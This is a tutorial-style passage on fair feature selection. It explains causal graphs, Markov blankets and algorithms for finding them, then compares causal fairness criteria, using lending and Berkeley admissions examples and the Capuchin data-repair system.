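# Using Markov blankets to separate admissible from inadmissible features in fair prediction

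## Sensitive attributes, causal graphs and Markov blankets

A predictive model learns from past records to estimate an outcome for a new person, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. The records usually contain, or at least reflect, attributes such as sex and race on which it may be illegal or unethical to base a prediction. Such an attribute is called the sensitive attribute, S. The recorded outcome the model learns from is the target, Y, the model's output is the prediction, Ŷ, and the remaining columns of the data are the features. Fair feature selection means choosing features so that S influences Ŷ only through routes people accept. A feature is admissible if S is allowed to influence Ŷ through it, and inadmissible otherwise.

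Deleting the column that holds S does not achieve this, because other columns carry the same information. Where neighbourhoods are racially segregated, a postcode reveals a good deal about race, so a model trained without race can still learn to treat people differently by postcode. If the postcode is deleted too, surnames and schools can also reveal race. A developer who removed everything associated with race might have little left to predict with, since income and employment history are often associated with it as well.

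One family of methods tries to sort the features using a causal graph. These methods find two sets of variables, the Markov blanket of Y and the Markov blanket of S, and compare them to decide which features a model may use. Causal graphs and Markov blankets both come from older work on probability and prediction that was not about fairness.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one variable to another means direct causal influence. No route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. A toy model of lending will serve as the standing example:

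sex S → occupation Z → income X → repayment Y

Real lending is more complicated, but in this simple chain, sex affects which jobs people hold, jobs affect income, and income affects repayment. The absence of an arrow from S to Y represents the assumption that sex affects repayment only through occupation and then income.

If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. In the chain, occupation is the child of sex and the parent of income. Two variables that share a child are spouses. The chain has no spouses because no variable in it has two parents. A variable's descendants are its children, their children, and so on.

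Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them does not change the probabilities for the other. In the lending chain, repayment is independent of sex given income, so among people who earn the same, men and women repay at the same rate. In real data, holding a variable fixed can greatly change an association. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35 percent of the women, a case discussed in Ling, Xu and colleagues' (2023) work on fair feature selection. Yet four of the six largest departments admitted a higher share of women than of men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

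Holding a variable fixed can remove an association or create one, depending on how the arrows meet at that variable. They can meet in three ways.

| Pattern | Example | Are the two ends associated? | And with the middle held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | sex → occupation → income | Yes | No |
| Fork | income ← occupation → wearing a uniform | Yes | No |
| Collider | repayment → default mark on the credit file ← mix-up at the credit bureau | No | Yes |

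A collider differs from the other structures because fixing a common effect can make its two independent causes dependent. For example, whether a borrower repays is unrelated to whether the credit bureau confuses two people's files. But if the borrower's file shows a default, either the borrower failed to repay or the bureau made a mistake. Learning that the bureau made a mistake then makes a real default less likely.

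The d-separation rule extends these patterns to paths of any length. A set of variables K blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in K. K also blocks a path that contains a collider if neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in K. If K blocks every path between two variables, K d-separates them. In the lending chain, either income or occupation alone d-separates repayment from sex.

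Two assumptions connect the graph with data. Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, so variables that are d-separated in the graph are conditionally independent in the data. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every conditional independence in the data corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. Since the path from sex to repayment is open when no variable is conditioned on, faithful lending data must show some difference in repayment between men and women. Faithfulness fails if, for instance, the effects along two causal paths cancel exactly.

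The last basic notion is intervention, for which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator. The expression do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside and erasing every arrow into X, leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. This differs from observing that X equals x. If a lender observes that an applicant has a high income, the applicant is more likely to have a well-paid occupation, and to belong to whichever sex holds more of the well-paid jobs. If a government gave everyone the same income, the lender could not infer anything about occupation or sex from income, but income would still affect repayment.

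### The Markov blanket

The Markov blanket (MB) of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that makes it independent of all the rest. Most of the fairness literature uses the term this way, but the survey *Causality-based Feature Selection* (Yu, Guo et al., 2019) uses "blanket" for any set with this property, so that all the other columns taken together always count as one, and reserves "Markov boundary" for the smallest. Pearl proved that in a faithful graph the smallest set is unique and consists of the variable's parents, children and spouses.

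In the lending chain, repayment (Y) has one parent, income (X), and no children, so MB(Y) = {X}. Sex (S) has no parents and one child, occupation (Z), which has no other parent, so MB(S) = {Z}.

Suppose the graph also includes the credit file, with D the default mark, E the mix-up at the bureau, and arrows Y → D ← E. Then MB(Y) = {X, D, E}. The default mark is a child of repayment, and the mix-up is a spouse. The mix-up is unrelated to repayment on its own, but it belongs in the blanket because it helps to interpret the default mark. MB(S) does not change.

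If the region where people grew up also affects their occupation, region becomes a spouse of sex and MB(S) grows to {occupation, region}, even though men and women grow up in every region in equal numbers. So a feature can belong to MB(S) without carrying any information about S by itself.

A default mark appears on file only after a borrower has failed to pay, so a lender weighing a new application would not have it. Children of the target are more useful when the target is a hidden condition whose effects are already visible. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the blanket of lung cancer has smoking and genetics as parents, coughing and fatigue as children, and allergy as a spouse. Allergy and lung cancer are unrelated in the general population but related among people who cough. A smoker's yellow fingers also predict lung cancer well but lie outside the blanket.

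The word "spouse" can have a different meaning in recent papers. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs that allow for unmeasured variables, and it calls two variables spouses if a double-headed arrow joins them, rather than if they share a child.

### Why the blanket is enough for prediction

For a model that predicts Y, the property that matters is

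P(Y | all features) = P(Y | MB(Y)).

*Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) states the equation in this form and illustrates it with a graph of six features. Four of them form the Markov blanket, and the other two add no information once those four are known.

The reason is visible in the algebra. By the Markov condition, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents. For the lending graph with the credit file added, the product is

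P(S) · P(Z | S) · P(X | Z) · P(Y | X) · P(E) · P(D | Y, E).

To find the probability of repayment given everything else, we fix the other variables at their observed values and compare the product for Y = repaid with the product for Y = defaulted. Factors without Y are the same in both products and cancel. This leaves P(Y | X) · P(D | Y, E), which contains only X, D and E besides Y. The same reasoning works in any causal graph, because Y appears only in its own factor, along with its parents, and in each child's factor, along with that child's other parents. This argument needs only the Markov condition, and faithfulness guarantees that no smaller set of variables would be enough.

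In the lending chain, P(Y | S, Z, X) = P(Y | X), so an ideal model makes the same predictions with or without the sex column, S. Deleting the column therefore doesn't reduce accuracy or remove the influence of sex on the predictions.

*Towards Principled Feature Selection* (Tsamardinos and Aliferis, 2003) connected an existing classification of features by relevance to the Markov blanket, and *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection* (Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues, 2010) explains the connection for faithful data. Strongly relevant features, which contain information about the target that no other variable supplies, are the members of the blanket. Weakly relevant features, which are informative but redundant, are the variables outside the blanket that are connected to the target by some path. Features with no path to the target are irrelevant.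 In the lending chain, income is strongly relevant, while sex and occupation are weakly relevant.

Aliferis and colleagues claim that the blanket is the best feature set under two conditions. The learning method must be able to learn P(Y | MB(Y)), and the measure of success must require the exact probabilities from as few variables as possible. Suppose repayment rises steeply with income at the bottom of the scale and then levels off. A model that can fit only a straight line gets the curve wrong, and it may well do better if it is also given occupation, or even sex, which would be redundant if the model could fit the curve. The second condition fails for a lender who cares only whether repayment is more likely than not, since that lender can drop any member of the blanket that never changes that prediction.

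### Finding a blanket from data

Moore and colleagues assume that the graph is known in advance. Usually it is not, so an algorithm has to find the blanket from the data using statistical tests of conditional independence, which check whether two variables are independent once others are held fixed.

The first published algorithm with a proof of correctness was grow-shrink, which Dimitris Margaritis and Sebastian Thrun presented in 1999 in *Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods*. They wanted a faster way to learn whole graphs, not a way to select features. The algorithm starts with an empty candidate set. In the growing phase, it repeatedly adds a variable that depends on the target given the current candidates, until no such variable is left. In the shrinking phase, it removes any candidate that is independent of the target given the other candidates. Here is a run on the lending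 chain with repayment as the target, assuming that every test gives the right answer and that the algorithm happens to take the variables from left to right.

| Phase | Test against repayment | Result | Candidate set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | sex, nothing held fixed | dependent | {S} |
| Grow | occupation, given sex | dependent | {S, Z} |
| Grow | income, given sex and occupation | dependent | {S, Z, X} |
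| Shrink | sex, given occupation and income | independent | {Z, X} |
| Shrink | occupation, given income | independent | {X} |
| Shrink | income, nothing held fixed | dependent | {X} |

The algorithm added sex and occupation because income, the variable that separates them from repayment, was not yet in the set. The shrinking phase removes such variables. If the algorithm had started with income, it would have rejected the other two immediately. When the data include the credit file, the growing phase must also retest variables it has already rejected, because the bureau's mix-up becomes relevant only after the default mark is in the set.

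Grow-shrink's weakness is that it needs a lot of data. Each test holds the entire candidate set fixed, and with yes/no variables a set of k candidates splits the records into 2^k groups. Yu and colleagues report a common rule of thumb that a test is reliable only with an average of at least five records for every combination of values. Ten yes/no candidates, plus the target and the variable under test, would therefore require 20,480 records, and twenty candidates would require about 21 million. Aliferis and colleagues judge the algorithm impractical for many typical datasets because a shortage of records forces it to stop before it has found the whole blanket.

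A successor, IAMB, eases the problem by always adding the variable with the strongest remaining association to the target. In the lending chain, it correctly adds income first and collects fewer false candidates. But it still conditions on every variable it has collected so far.

Divide-and-conquer algorithms, of which MMMB and HITON-MB (both from 2003) are the best known, need less data because they search for the parts of the blanket separately. They start with the target's parents and children. These stay dependent on the target whatever else is held fixed, so the algorithm can discard a variable as soon as it finds any set of current candidates, even an empty one, that separates the variable from the target. When the target is repayment, holding income fixed rules out sex and occupation. The mix-up is independent of repayment with nothing held fixed, so the algorithm discards it too,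 leaving income and the default mark.

In its second step, the algorithm searches for spouses. It finds the parents and children of each variable it has kept, which brings back the mix-up as a parent of the default mark. It then checks whether the mix-up is independent of repayment under some condition and becomes dependent once the default mark is also held fixed. The mix-up passes this check, so it is a spouse. Occupation also comes back, as a parent of income, but it fails the check because fixing income separates it from repayment.

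MMMB and HITON-MB differ mainly in how they pick the next candidate in the first stage. HITON-MB takes the variable with the strongest unconditional association with the target. MMMB computes each variable's association with the target conditional on every subset of the current candidates, scores the variable by the weakest of these associations, and takes the variable with the highest score. Both methods need far fewer records than grow-shrink but more computing time, because the number of subsets to try grows quickly.

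Early versions of these algorithms had errors, so one should take some care over which version of the software one uses. Aliferis, Tsamardinos and Statnikov, in *HITON*, presented their algorithm as sound given faithful data, enough records for the tests and a sufficiently powerful classifier. Other researchers then showed that the original MMMB and HITON-MB could both return a wrong blanket even from faithful data. The first stage sometimes let in variables that were neither parents nor children, and the search for spouses was also faulty. The main repair was a symmetry check, which accepts A as a parent or child of B only if a search from A also finds B. Aliferis and colleagues built the corrections into a general framework in 2010.

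All of these algorithms depend on assumptions about where the data came from. *Salesforce CausalAI Library* (2023), which documents a software package that includes grow-shrink, lists four: the Markov condition, faithfulness, no hidden common causes and no cycles. Li and colleagues write that most blanket algorithms also assume no selection bias. This is awkward in lending, where a bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved.

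Even a correct blanket found in this way does not show the direction of the arrows. Grow-shrink returns a set of variables without distinguishing parents, children and spouses. The divide-and-conquer methods do separate the spouses, but often no method can determine direction from observational data alone. Reversing every arrow in the lending chain, so that repayment causes income and occupation causes sex, gives a graph with the same conditional independences and therefore the same blankets. Prediction does not require knowing the direction of the arrows, but assessing fairness does, because it depends on how S comes to influence the outcome.

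### Prediction and permission

A lender who followed the theory of feature selection would compute MB(Y), keep income, drop sex and occupation, and have the best predictor that the lending chain allows. If higher earners repay more often, and men earn more than women because they hold different jobs, that predictor will score men higher on average, and the whole difference will come from sex by way of occupation. Ling and colleagues object more generally that existing algorithms for blanket-based feature selection do not take fairness into account, and that the blankets they select "may lead to discrimination".

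Two people can agree on every arrow in the graph, both blankets and every probability, and still disagree about whether a bank may use income. One may hold that income is a proper basis for lending whatever its causes, and the other that a bank should not pass on the effects of a divided job market. A better test or larger dataset would not resolve their disagreement. The blankets show that X predicts repayment (MB(Y) = {X}) and that sex is independent of the other variables given Z (MB(S) = {Z}). It remains open whether comparing the two sets can show which features are fair to use, or whether somebody has to decide that first.

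## Causal definitions of admissible influence

We can judge a rule for selecting features only after stating which influences of S on the prediction would be acceptable. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) examines nineteen definitions of fairness that rely on causality. Other definitions rely on statistics alone. The definitions differ in what they rule out and in how much a user must know about the causal graph.

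### Parity criteria and the Berkeley case

The simplest definition, demographic parity, requires a model to give the favourable prediction equally often in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

Berkeley's admissions in 1973, with their higher rate for men, violate it. (Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, put the gap at 14 percent, which fits the often-used data on the six largest departments.) Anyone who accepts women's choice of more selective departments as a reason for the gap will prefer conditional statistical parity, which compares men and women with the same values a of the declared admissible set A:

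P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, A = a).

In *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019) judge that Berkeley roughly satisfied this second criterion, with department as the admissible feature.

A simplified version of the Berkeley case helps compare the definitions. Suppose a university has two departments, neither of which considers sex in admissions. The first admits 60 percent of its applicants and the second admits 20 percent. Three quarters of the men apply to the first department, but only one quarter of the women do. The university then admits 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women. This violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points but satisfies conditional statistical parity given department. The causal graph is sex → department → admission.

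Salimi, Howe and Suciu use two invented colleges to show that both criteria can go wrong. The application shares in the table follow from their admission rates.

| | Men applying there | Men admitted | Women applying there | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College I, department A | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| College I, department B | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| College I, overall | | 32% | | 32% |
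| College II, department A | 10% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| College II, department B | 90% | 44.4% | 50% | 20% |
| College II, overall | | 50% | | 50% |

College I admits people on the basis of hobbies, which in this example are a proxy for sex. Each department discriminates heavily, in opposite directions, and the overall admission rates for men and women are equal. Conditional statistical parity detects this discrimination, but demographic parity does not.

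In College II, both departments admit exactly the qualified applicants, and half of each sex is qualified. Sex has no influence on any decision, yet men are admitted at a higher rate in both departments. Department choice is a collider, affected by both sex and qualifications, so holding it fixed makes the two dependent. For example, the few men who apply to department A are the qualified ones. Conditional statistical parity is therefore violated even though there is no discrimination.

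Plečko and Bareinboim argue that statistical measures alone cannot separate the causal mechanisms behind a disparity, no matter how large the sample is.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. To make this precise they need a structural causal model. This is a causal graph with an equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its parents and from background factors U that nobody recorded. Write W for a person's recorded features other than S, and Ŷ(S←s) for the prediction after setting S to s in the equations. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every w, every y and every pair of values s and s′,

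P(Ŷ(S←s) = y | W = w, S = s) = P(Ŷ(S←s′) = y | W = w, S = s).

Both sides of the equation condition on the person's actual data. These data are evidence about the background factors, which stay the same when S changes.

Take the lending chain, sex → occupation → income → repayment, and suppose that occupation is a pay grade Z = S + U_Z and that income in thousands is X = 10·Z + U_X, with S = 1 for men and 0 for women. A woman has grade 3 and an income of 32. Computing her counterfactual takes three steps:

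1. Work out the background factors from her data. Here U_Z = 3 and U_X = 2.
2. Replace the value of S with 1.
3. Run the equations again. As a man she would have had grade 4 and an income of 42.

A model that scores her on income would have scored her higher if she were a man, so it is not counterfactually fair. A model that used only U_Z and U_X would be counterfactually fair, because those numbers would be the same if she were a man.

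The example illustrates the paper's first lemma, that any function of non-descendants of S is counterfactually fair. Changing S in the equations can alter only its descendants, so non-descendants keep their distribution, and so does anything computed from them. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a model may also use descendants of S if their dependence on S cancels out overall, though this does not happen in general.

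Kusner and colleagues give a case where it does happen. People of a certain race prefer red cars, and so do aggressive drivers, but race has nothing to do with accidents. With X for the car's colour, U for aggressiveness and Y for the accident rate, let X = αS + βU and Y = γU. An insurer that regresses Y on X alone charges one race more. If the insurer adds race to the regression, the fitted prediction is

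Ŷ = (γ/β)·X − (αγ/β)·S = γU,

and the effect of race disappears. So deleting the sensitive column can introduce unfairness that the complete data would have avoided.

In many problems, nearly all the recorded features are descendants of S. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from survey data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They believed that race and sex affected every recorded score, so the lemma ruled out every feature. They instead postulated hidden variables, using a single "knowledge" factor behind all the scores in one model and a separate error term for each score in another. The root mean squared error was 0.873 with all features, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 with the knowledge factor, and 0.918 with the error terms. The loss of accuracy is fairly small, but the two models are fair only if the postulated equations are right. Kusner and colleagues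 acknowledge that such equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same distribution.

Counterfactual fairness is close to demographic parity when S has no causes in common with the other variables. Women's predictions with S set to "man" then have the same distribution as men's actual predictions, so if the switch changes no woman's prediction, the two groups' predictions have the same distribution. In practice, parity can fail because developers have to estimate the background factors, and the estimates may be distributed differently in the two groups. Kusner and colleagues therefore derive parity only for models whose background factors are fully determined by the recorded data. The relationship is still disputed, as the titles *Counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity* and *Counterfactual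 Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) show. Parity clearly does not imply counterfactual fairness, since College I has parity but would often decide differently if the applicant were of the other sex.

In the simplified Berkeley example, a model that reproduces the university's decisions from department can't be counterfactually fair, because nothing in the graph causes sex and the admission rates differ by 20 points. Some women who applied to the selective department would have applied to the other one if they had been men.

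### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, reject that conclusion. They hold that the effect of sex through the choice of department is not unfair, and that a definition of fairness should cover only the unfair paths. This requires dividing the effect of S among the paths of the graph.

Let M be the department, and let Ŷ(s, M(s′)) be the prediction if a person's sex were s but they had applied where they would have applied with sex s′. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, use this mixed quantity, written here for the prediction, to define

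- the direct effect, E[Ŷ(s, M(s′))] − E[Ŷ(s′)], and
- the indirect effect, E[Ŷ(s)] − E[Ŷ(s, M(s′))].

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total causal effect, E[Ŷ(s)] − E[Ŷ(s′)]. Suppose both departments in the simplified Berkeley example favour women by 4 points, admitting 64 and 24 percent of them, while men's rates stay at 60 and 20 percent. The university then admits 34 percent of women and 50 percent of men. Changing sex from woman to man has a direct effect of −4 points and an indirect effect of +20. The overall gap is therefore 16 points in favour of men even though each department slightly favours women, much as in the real Berkeley admissions.

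To compute the direct effect from data, an analyst takes the difference between men's and women's admission rates in each department and averages these differences, weighting each department by the share of women who applied to it. This works only if no unmeasured variable affects both the department and the decision. Without the qualifications column, the same calculation for College II gives a direct effect of 22 points in men's favour, but the true effect is zero.

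The same idea extends to any set of paths. Variables respond as if S were s along the chosen paths and as if S were s′ along all others. In an example that Salimi and co-workers use elsewhere, sex affects hobbies (H), hobbies affect both the department and the decision, and sex also affects the department directly. The effect along sex → hobbies → admission alone is

E[Ŷ(H(s), M(s′, H(s′)))] − E[Ŷ(s′)].

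The admissions office sees the hobbies of someone with sex s, but the department is the one that someone with sex s′ and the matching hobbies would have chosen.

A model is fair in this sense if the effect along the paths labelled unfair is zero, or small enough. Labelling every path unfair gives counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out. The mathematics does not determine which paths are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice a "domain specific issue" and give the example of a fitness test, which may be appropriate in hiring for construction but not for accounting. Plečko and Bareinboim connect this choice to the legal idea of business necessity.

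Leaving S out of a model's inputs removes the direct path from S to Ŷ. The indirect paths are harder to remove, and there are two main proposals. Nabi and Shpitser look for a probability distribution as close as possible to the real one in which the unfair effect lies within a tolerated range, and predict from that. Chiappa and Gillam object that this requires averaging over every descendant of S on an unfair path, which discards information specific to the applicant. They prefer to correct the descendants' values. If the arrow from sex to occupation is the unfair one, and men are the baseline, the woman in the lending example gets a corrected grade of 4 and a corrected income of 42. The model scores her on these values, which still reflect her unusual ability or luck.

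Feature selection can't make such corrections, because it either keeps a column or drops it. When only part of the information in a column is fair, any selection rule will be too strict or too lenient.

So far all the paths start with an arrow out of S. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim added a third part in 2018, the spurious effect, which comes from common causes of S and the outcome. With s₀ and s₁ as the two groups, their three quantities are

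- DE(s₀, s₁ | s) = P(Ŷ(s₁, M(s₀)) = 1 | S = s) − P(Ŷ(s₀) = 1 | S = s)
- IE(s₀, s₁ | s) = P(Ŷ(s₀, M(s₁)) = 1 | S = s) − P(Ŷ(s₀) = 1 | S = s)
- SE(s₀, s₁) = P(Ŷ(s₀) = 1 | S = s₁) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s₀).

The spurious effect compares the two groups as if everyone had S = s₀. Any difference that remains must come from something other than S. The observed gap between the groups splits exactly:

The difference in positive prediction rates between groups s₁ and s₀ of the sensitive attribute S combines a spurious effect (SE), an indirect effect (IE) and a direct effect (DE): P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s₁) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s₀) = SE(s₀, s₁) + IE(s₀, s₁ | s₁) − DE(s₁, s₀ | s₁).

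The direct effect has a minus sign because it runs in the opposite direction, from s₁ to s₀. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies the decomposition to race and recidivism scores and gives birthplace as an example of a common cause.

A common cause can hide discrimination completely. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that fires the same share of teachers, 5.8 percent, whether their pupils started the year at a high or a low level. School location affects both the pupils' level and the firings. The system would fire 13 percent of teachers if they all had pupils who started at a low level, but 4.4 percent if they all had pupils who started at a high level.

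Spurious influence may be unfair, but *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) observes that causal definitions generally permit it because it is not an effect of S. Counterfactual fairness therefore lets a model use the causes of S, such as the mother's race when S is race and the mother's race is a separate column. Kusner and colleagues reply that the mistake is leaving the mother's race off the list of sensitive attributes. This matters for blanket methods because MB(S) contains the parents of S as well as its children.

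These effects are hard to measure. *Fair Enough?* (2023) warns that the more finely the paths are divided, the more likely it is that observational data cannot determine them. When there is an unmeasured confounder, *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds on all three effects instead of single values. When the data do not determine an effect, Nabi and Shpitser would rather make no correction until a better method arrives than make an improper one that preserves the discrimination.

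### Resolving variables and proxies

Labelling every path is tedious. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) labels variables instead. A resolving variable is one that S influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A variable shows unresolved discrimination if it is not resolving and some directed path from S reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. In the Berkeley example, department is the natural candidate for a resolving variable. If it is treated as one, a prediction based on department alone shows no unresolved discrimination. If income is the only resolving variable in the lending chain, a model may use income but not occupation.

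Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic viewpoint, because every path from S is suspect until someone clears it. From what they call the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. A proxy is a descendant of S, such as a name, that someone has decided should not affect the prediction. A model is free of proxy discrimination based on P if

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

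The two viewpoints treat unlabelled variables differently. If department is resolving and nobody has labelled hobbies, the skeptic forbids the path sex → hobbies → admission, while the benevolent observer allows it.

As in the red-car case, a model may need the offending column in order to cancel its influence. Suppose a proxy affects another feature, X = α·S + β·P + N, where N is noise, and the model is Ŷ = λ₁·P + λ₂·X. Setting P to p gives

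Ŷ = (λ₁ + λ₂β)·p + λ₂·(α·S + N).

The proxy P has no influence if λ₁ = −λ₂β. Deleting P leaves the term λ₂β·p in place. Deletion removes the proxy's influence when no directed path leads from P to a feature that the model uses.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that, even when the resolving variables are known, no criterion computed from the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two graphs that can produce identical data, one with unresolved discrimination and one without. The result does not rule out blanket methods altogether, because the two graphs can produce identical data only if faithfulness fails. But Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such failures are not just rare accidents, since a developer who tunes a model to cancel an influence creates one deliberately.

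### Interventional and justifiable fairness

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, wanted a definition that would ask less of the user than a full structural model. They start from a single comparison between interventions. For a set K of variables other than S and the prediction, a model is K-fair if, for every setting k and every outcome y,

P(Ŷ = y | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(S = 1), do(K = k)).

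With K empty, this compares only averages, which can hide unequal treatment. Suppose applicants choose between two departments without regard to sex, half of each sex is qualified, and one department admits exactly the qualified men while the other admits exactly the qualified women. The university admits a quarter of each sex (the paper prints one half), so the model is K-fair for the empty set. If we also fix the department, the first one admits half of the men and no women. Salimi and colleagues therefore call a model interventionally fair only if it is K-fair for every K.

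This partly answers an objection from Kusner and colleagues that criteria based on average effects allow half the population to gain from discrimination while the other half loses. But K can contain only recorded variables. Salimi and colleagues give the example of a university that tosses a hidden coin for each applicant to decide whether to prefer men or women. Every applicant would get the opposite decision if their sex were different, yet the process counts as interventionally fair. Ordinary counterfactual fairness also misses the discrimination, because it compares probabilities, and both are one half. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version that requires a person's actual and counterfactual predictions to be equal with certainty. Salimi and colleagues write that this version also misses the case, but its formula does flag it, since the two predictions always differ.

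Interventional fairness is too strict for most uses. The simplified Berkeley example fails it with K empty, because the admission rates are 50 percent and 30 percent. Salimi and colleagues therefore ask the user to divide the features into an admissible set A and an inadmissible set I. A model is justifiably fair if it is K-fair for every K that contains all of A. When A is empty, justifiable fairness is the same as interventional fairness.

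By their Theorem 3.5, the model is justifiably fair if "all directed paths from S to O go through an admissible attribute", where O is their symbol for the prediction Ŷ. This holds because intervening on the admissible features removes the arrows into them, which cuts every such path. The converse also holds if the distribution is faithful to the graph. Suppose some directed path from S to Ŷ avoids A, and let K be every variable not on this path. Then K contains A, and intervening on K leaves only this path, so the prediction still changes with S.

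### Verdicts on the simplified Berkeley

The table applies each criterion to a model that reproduces the simplified university's admission rates from department alone.

| Criterion | What the user must supply besides data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Nothing | Fails |
| Conditional statistical parity | A list of admissible features | Passes if department is on the list |
| Counterfactual fairness | A full structural model, or at least the non-descendants of S | Fails |
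| Path-specific fairness | A graph with labelled paths, and assumptions that let the data determine the effects | Passes if the path through department is fair |
| No unresolved discrimination | A graph with labelled resolving variables | Passes if department is resolving |
| No proxy discrimination | A graph with labelled proxies | Passes unless department is a proxy |
| Interventional fairness | A graph | Fails |
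| Justifiable fairness | A list of admissible features, and either a graph or an independence test | Passes if department is on the list |

The three criteria that fail the model outright do not take a judgement about department as an input, while the others return whatever judgement the user entered. Kusner and colleagues, whose own definition fails the model, do not insist on that result. They suggest that if the applicant controls the choice of department, one could decide that sex is not a protected attribute in this setting, or adopt a version of their definition restricted to unfair paths.

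### From the Markov boundary to repaired data

Justifiable fairness needs the least from the user because of a second theorem in *Capuchin*, which replaces the graph with a Markov blanket. Theorem 3.7 gives a sufficient condition:

MB(Ŷ) ⊆ A.

Salimi and colleagues, who call MB the Markov boundary, prove the theorem without assuming faithfulness. The theorem concerns the blanket of the prediction, whereas feature selection usually computes the blanket of the target Y. A prediction has no children in the graph, so its blanket consists of the inputs the model uses. The condition therefore means that the model uses only admissible features.

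The blanket condition is not necessary for justifiable fairness. Suppose occupation is the only admissible feature in the lending chain and a model uses only income. Then MB(Ŷ) = {income}, which lies outside A. But the only path from sex to the prediction runs through occupation, so the model is justifiably fair by the path theorem. A user who relied on the blanket condition would drop income unnecessarily.

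To get a condition that can be checked before any model exists, Salimi and colleagues move from Ŷ to Y. They assume a "reasonable" classifier, one whose predictions approximate the true probability of Y given its inputs. Their Corollary 3.8 then offers two routes to a justifiably fair model. In the first, Y is independent of the model's inadmissible inputs given its admissible ones. In the second, the inputs include all of A, and Y is independent of the whole set I given A. As printed, the corollary leaves S out of both conditions, because S belongs neither to A nor to I. If S is among the inputs this is a real gap, since Y could depend on S directly. The paper's later sections use the stronger condition

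Y ⊥ (S, I) | A,

which means that once the admissible features are known, neither the sensitive attribute nor the inadmissible features carry any further information about the target. In faithful data this is the same as requiring MB(Y) ⊆ A. The lending chain satisfies it if income is admissible.

Real data often violate the condition. One remedy is to train on A alone, which guarantees fairness but can reduce accuracy. Capuchin, a system built by Salimi and colleagues, instead changes the training records until the independence holds. Suppose 40 applicants have identical admissible features, and 12 of the 20 men and 8 of the 20 women were accepted. A repair could change both counts to 10, then equalize the acceptance rates of men and women in every other group with identical admissible features.

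Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every dataset. The system offers several approximations. The simplest, independent coupling, replaces each count with the one that independence would predict, as in the example. Another factorises the table of counts. A third treats each possible record as a yes/no variable and uses a maximum satisfiability solver to meet the independence constraint while adding and deleting as few records as possible. The guarantee holds on new data if each admissible group has the same mix of S and I there as in the repaired data. Independent coupling preserves that mix by construction, and the other methods only approximately.

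Salimi and colleagues tested the system on two standard datasets, using grow-shrink to find the blankets. One, the Adult census data, has about 48,000 records and a yes/no target for high income. They declared marital status inadmissible and features such as occupation, education, age and working hours admissible. The dataset reports household income for married people and contains more married men than married women, so marital status partly stands in for sex. The researchers measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a favourable prediction for men and women with the same admissible features. A partial repair with the satisfiability solver removed almost half the discrimination and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

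The repairs reduced bias about as much as dropping sex and marital status did, with much higher accuracy. Salimi and colleagues attribute the extra accuracy to the system enforcing the independence only approximately. So some of the advantage over deletion may come from information that a strict repair would have removed. The measure of discrimination also depends on the declared set A, so someone who considered occupation inadmissible would get different figures from the same predictions.

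The second dataset covers about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool called COMPAS had scored for the risk of reoffending. With prior convictions, charge severity and age declared admissible, the odds ratio between racial groups was 0.7 to 0.9 for actual reoffending and 0.3 to 0.5 for the COMPAS scores, where 1 would mean no difference. The scores exaggerated the racial difference in odds by a factor of about two. On a coarsened version of these data, two earlier repair methods that aim at demographic parity increased the disparity among people with similar records, although the increase was not always statistically significant. Capuchin's satisfiability method was the best on the full Adult data but performed poorly on the coarsened datasets, where each group contained many records.

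Capuchin keeps the inadmissible columns and alters the records. SeqSel, a later algorithm, starts from the same kind of declared set but selects among the columns without changing the records.

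## Feature selection when admissible features are declared in advance

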